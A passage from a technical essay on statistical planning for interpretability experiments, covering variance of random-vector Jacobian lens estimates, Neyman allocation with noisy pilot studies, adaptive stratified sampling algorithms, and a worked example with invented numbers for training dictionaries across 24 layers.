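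If $d=4{,}096$, the squared size of the true matrix and the variance between prompts are both 1, and a forward pass takes as much compute as a backward pass, then $k^*$ is about 90 and $VC$ is about 8,400. The exact method uses 4,096 backward passes per prompt and has no random-vector noise, so its $VC$ is about 4,100. Even the best number of random vectors therefore gives about twice the variance of the exact method for the same compute.

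For the score of a single token, the comparison can reverse. If the score is the cosine between $G_ph$ and the token's unembedding direction, a single random vector adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1, regardless of $d$. If the cosine varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best number is 10 vectors per prompt, and $VC$ is 1.2, compared with 41 for the exact method. The two methods have the same $VC$ when the standard deviation between prompts is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016. We calculated these figures ourselves, and nobody appears to have published the variances needed to make the comparison for a real lens.

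Across a whole corpus of $n$ prompts with $k$ random vectors each, the random vectors leave noise of about $1/\sqrt{nk}$ in each token's cosine. The noise is 0.006 for *jspace-lenses*, with 1,000 prompts and 32 vectors each, and 0.035 for *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, with 100 prompts and 8 vectors each. The largest error among tens of thousands of tokens would be about four times as big, so in the second case an unrelated token could reach a cosine of 0.14 by chance. That paper does report large differences between refits with new random vectors. For its smallest instruction-tuned model, an AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts averaged 0.58 over five refits, with a spread of 0.11.

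A pilot can measure both variances by splitting its data in two ways. Splitting the prompts gives the total error, as before. Splitting each prompt's vectors in half and taking a quarter of the squared difference between the two halves' estimates gives $S_w^2/(nk)$. Subtracting this from the total leaves $S_b^2/n$. *RB-LDC* (2026), a coding method for image generators, also suggests comparing estimates from separate sets of random vectors.

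### The harm done by a noisy pilot

Suppose the pilot estimates each layer's $\sigma$ with independent errors of relative variance $v$. If we treat the estimates as exact and apply Neyman allocation to many layers, the summed variance is about $1+v$ times the minimum. An equal split gives $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$ times the minimum, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the true $\sigma$ values across layers. The pilot therefore helps only if $v$ is smaller than $\mathrm{CV}^2$, even before we count the data it uses.

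For $m$ pilot prompts, $v$ is roughly $R/(4m)$, where $R$ is the relative variance of the prompts' squared distances from the average. For a single number with a Gaussian distribution, $R$ is 2. In the invented 24-layer network with $\sigma$ from 1 to 4, $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is 0.13, so four prompts would be enough to break even in the Gaussian case. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where one prompt in a hundred has a derivative of 101 instead of 1, $R$ is 97 and breaking even would take nearly 190 prompts.

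Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found the same problem in experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. With 20 Gaussian observations in the pilot, Neyman allocation did worse than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 observations, the range was 0.81 to 1.23. For two groups, the approximation above gives a loss of $v/2$ and predicts upper limits of 1.40 and 1.23, close to their results. They also found that heavy-tailed data require larger pilots.

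Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated nine designs based on four published field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the average loss from Neyman allocation was infinite in six of the nine. In those designs, some pilots contained a group whose outcomes were all identical, so its estimated variance was zero and it received no further observations. In the design with separate strata, the loss was 72%, compared with 5.6% for an equal split.

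Yamin's remedy is to calculate a confidence interval for each standard deviation and apply Neyman's formula to the midpoints. If one group's interval is 0.20 to 0.40 and the other's is 0.10 to 0.30, the first gets 60% of the sample. The average loss was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of an equal split. With a pilot of 500, the rule achieved 47% of the possible gain in the stratified design, compared with 31% for ordinary Neyman allocation. However, the rule stays closer to an equal split when the intervals are wide because the highest and lowest possible outcomes are known. These limits cut off wide intervals and pull their midpoints together, but Jacobians have no such known limits.

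For layers, we can shrink the estimates directly. Let $\mathrm{CV}^2_{\text{obs}}$ be the squared coefficient of variation of the *estimated* $\sigma$ values, which includes their noise. Keep only a fraction

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{v}{\mathrm{CV}^2_{\text{obs}}}\right\}$$

of each estimate's distance from the average. If $\mathrm{CV}^2_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.20 and $v$ is 0.07, then $\lambda$ is 0.65, and a layer that appears twice as noisy as average gets 1.65 times the equal share. When the estimates differ no more than chance would produce, the result is an equal split. Cai and Rafi also tested rules that pull the allocation towards balance, and one of them gave the best trade-off in their simulations.

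Using the same pilot prompts at every layer also helps. An unusual set of prompts may then raise or lower all the noise estimates by the same factor, which does not change the allocation.

### Adjusting the plan as data arrive

The allocation can be revised after the pilot. *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods* (Jourdain and Etoré, 2007) updates it in rounds. In each round, every stratum gets at least one new draw. The algorithm then re-estimates the standard deviations from all the draws so far and allocates the round's remaining draws to minimise the estimator's variance at the end of the round. If the strata are equally weighted layers, this means raising each layer's total number of draws towards the same multiple of its estimated standard deviation, $\hat\sigma_h$. Any layer already above that level gets only the compulsory draw.

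The variance of the final estimate provably approaches what it would have been had the standard deviations been known from the start, if the variances are finite and the number of rounds grows more slowly than the number of draws. The proof concerns very large samples, so it does not rule out poor choices in the early rounds.

Carpentier and Munos proposed a more cautious algorithm, MC-UCB, in 2011. In the version in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (2012), it takes two draws from each stratum and then repeatedly samples the one with the largest value of

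$$\frac{w_h}{T_h}\left(\hat\sigma_h+\frac{A}{\sqrt{T_h}}\right),$$

where $T_h$ is the number of draws so far, $w_h$ is the stratum's size as a share of the whole, and $A$ is a constant. The term in brackets is an upper confidence bound, a value that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed. A stratum with few draws has a high bound, so the algorithm samples it again even if its first results happened to be similar.

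For estimates of averages, the pilot prompts can stay in the final sample. In the 24-layer network with 24,000 observations, the optimal plan gives the layer with the lowest variance 400 observations, so a pilot of up to 400 per layer wastes none. Heavy tails are still a danger, because a layer whose pilot missed the rare prompts with extreme values appears to have low variance and may get too few later prompts to correct the mistake.

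If the GPU time each layer needs is uncertain, the researcher can apply Kadane's ranking after the pilot, giving each new block of work to the layer with the largest expected fall in error per GPU-hour. If one layer takes more GPU time than expected relative to the others, the researcher can recalculate the order. For averages, Kadane requires that the decision to stop not depend on the results, so the researcher should not keep adding prompts until a lens gives the readouts they hoped for.

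### A plan for 24 layers

Suppose we want to train a dictionary of the same width at each of 24 layers and minimise the total unexplained variance, weighting all layers equally. Training takes most of the compute, and we have a budget of 2.4 billion activations, each used once, for an average of 100 million per layer. All the numbers below are invented.

For the pilot, we train three dictionaries at each layer, two on 1 million activations each and one on 4 million. This uses 144 million activations, or 6% of the budget, and we do not reuse the pilot dictionaries. If we assume $\beta=0.5$ at every layer and count activations in millions, the pilot errors give $B=2(E_1-E_4)$ and $F=2E_4-E_1$, where the subscripts are now the sample sizes. For simplicity, we also assume the layers fall into four groups of six.

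| Layers | Error at 1M | Error at 4M | $B$ | Floor | Planned activations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 147M |
| 7–12 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 93M |
| 13–18 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 77M |
| 19–24 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 59M |

The plan divides the remaining 2,256 million in proportion to $B^{2/3}$, the power-law rule for $\beta=0.5$. Layers 1 to 6 get the most data even though layers 7 to 18 had higher errors at 4 million.

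An equal split without a pilot would leave an average removable error of 0.0340. If the pilot used none of the data budget, the best division of the full budget would reduce this to 0.0325, or 4.4% lower. When the pilot's data is counted against the budget, the plan reaches 0.0335, only 1.4% below the equal split. With the floors included, average unexplained variance falls from 0.2890 to 0.2885. The early layers improve from 0.164 to 0.153, while the others get slightly worse.

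The pilot's measurement errors matter less here than the amount of data it uses. If repeated fits vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the resulting allocation mistakes raise the removable error by only about 0.1%. A pilot that used more than 8.5% of the budget would cancel the whole gain.

A smaller pilot would work better if noise changes smoothly with depth. Testing six evenly spaced layers and interpolating between them would use 1.5% of the budget and leave the removable error 3.6% lower than under an equal split. But this pilot could miss a single unusual layer, and unequal allocation helps most when there is one.

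The plan also extrapolates from 4 million activations to as many as 147 million, so we should check it during training. At 64 million, the error at an early layer should be about 0.18. If a dictionary trained to completion on that many activations has an error of 0.20 and has nearly stopped improving, the error floor is higher than we estimated from the pilot, and the remaining data would reduce error more at other layers. By the end of the plan, another 10 million activations would lower the error by less than 0.002 at any layer. Someone who considers that negligible can stop sooner, but should report the final error on data that wasn't used to decide when to stop.
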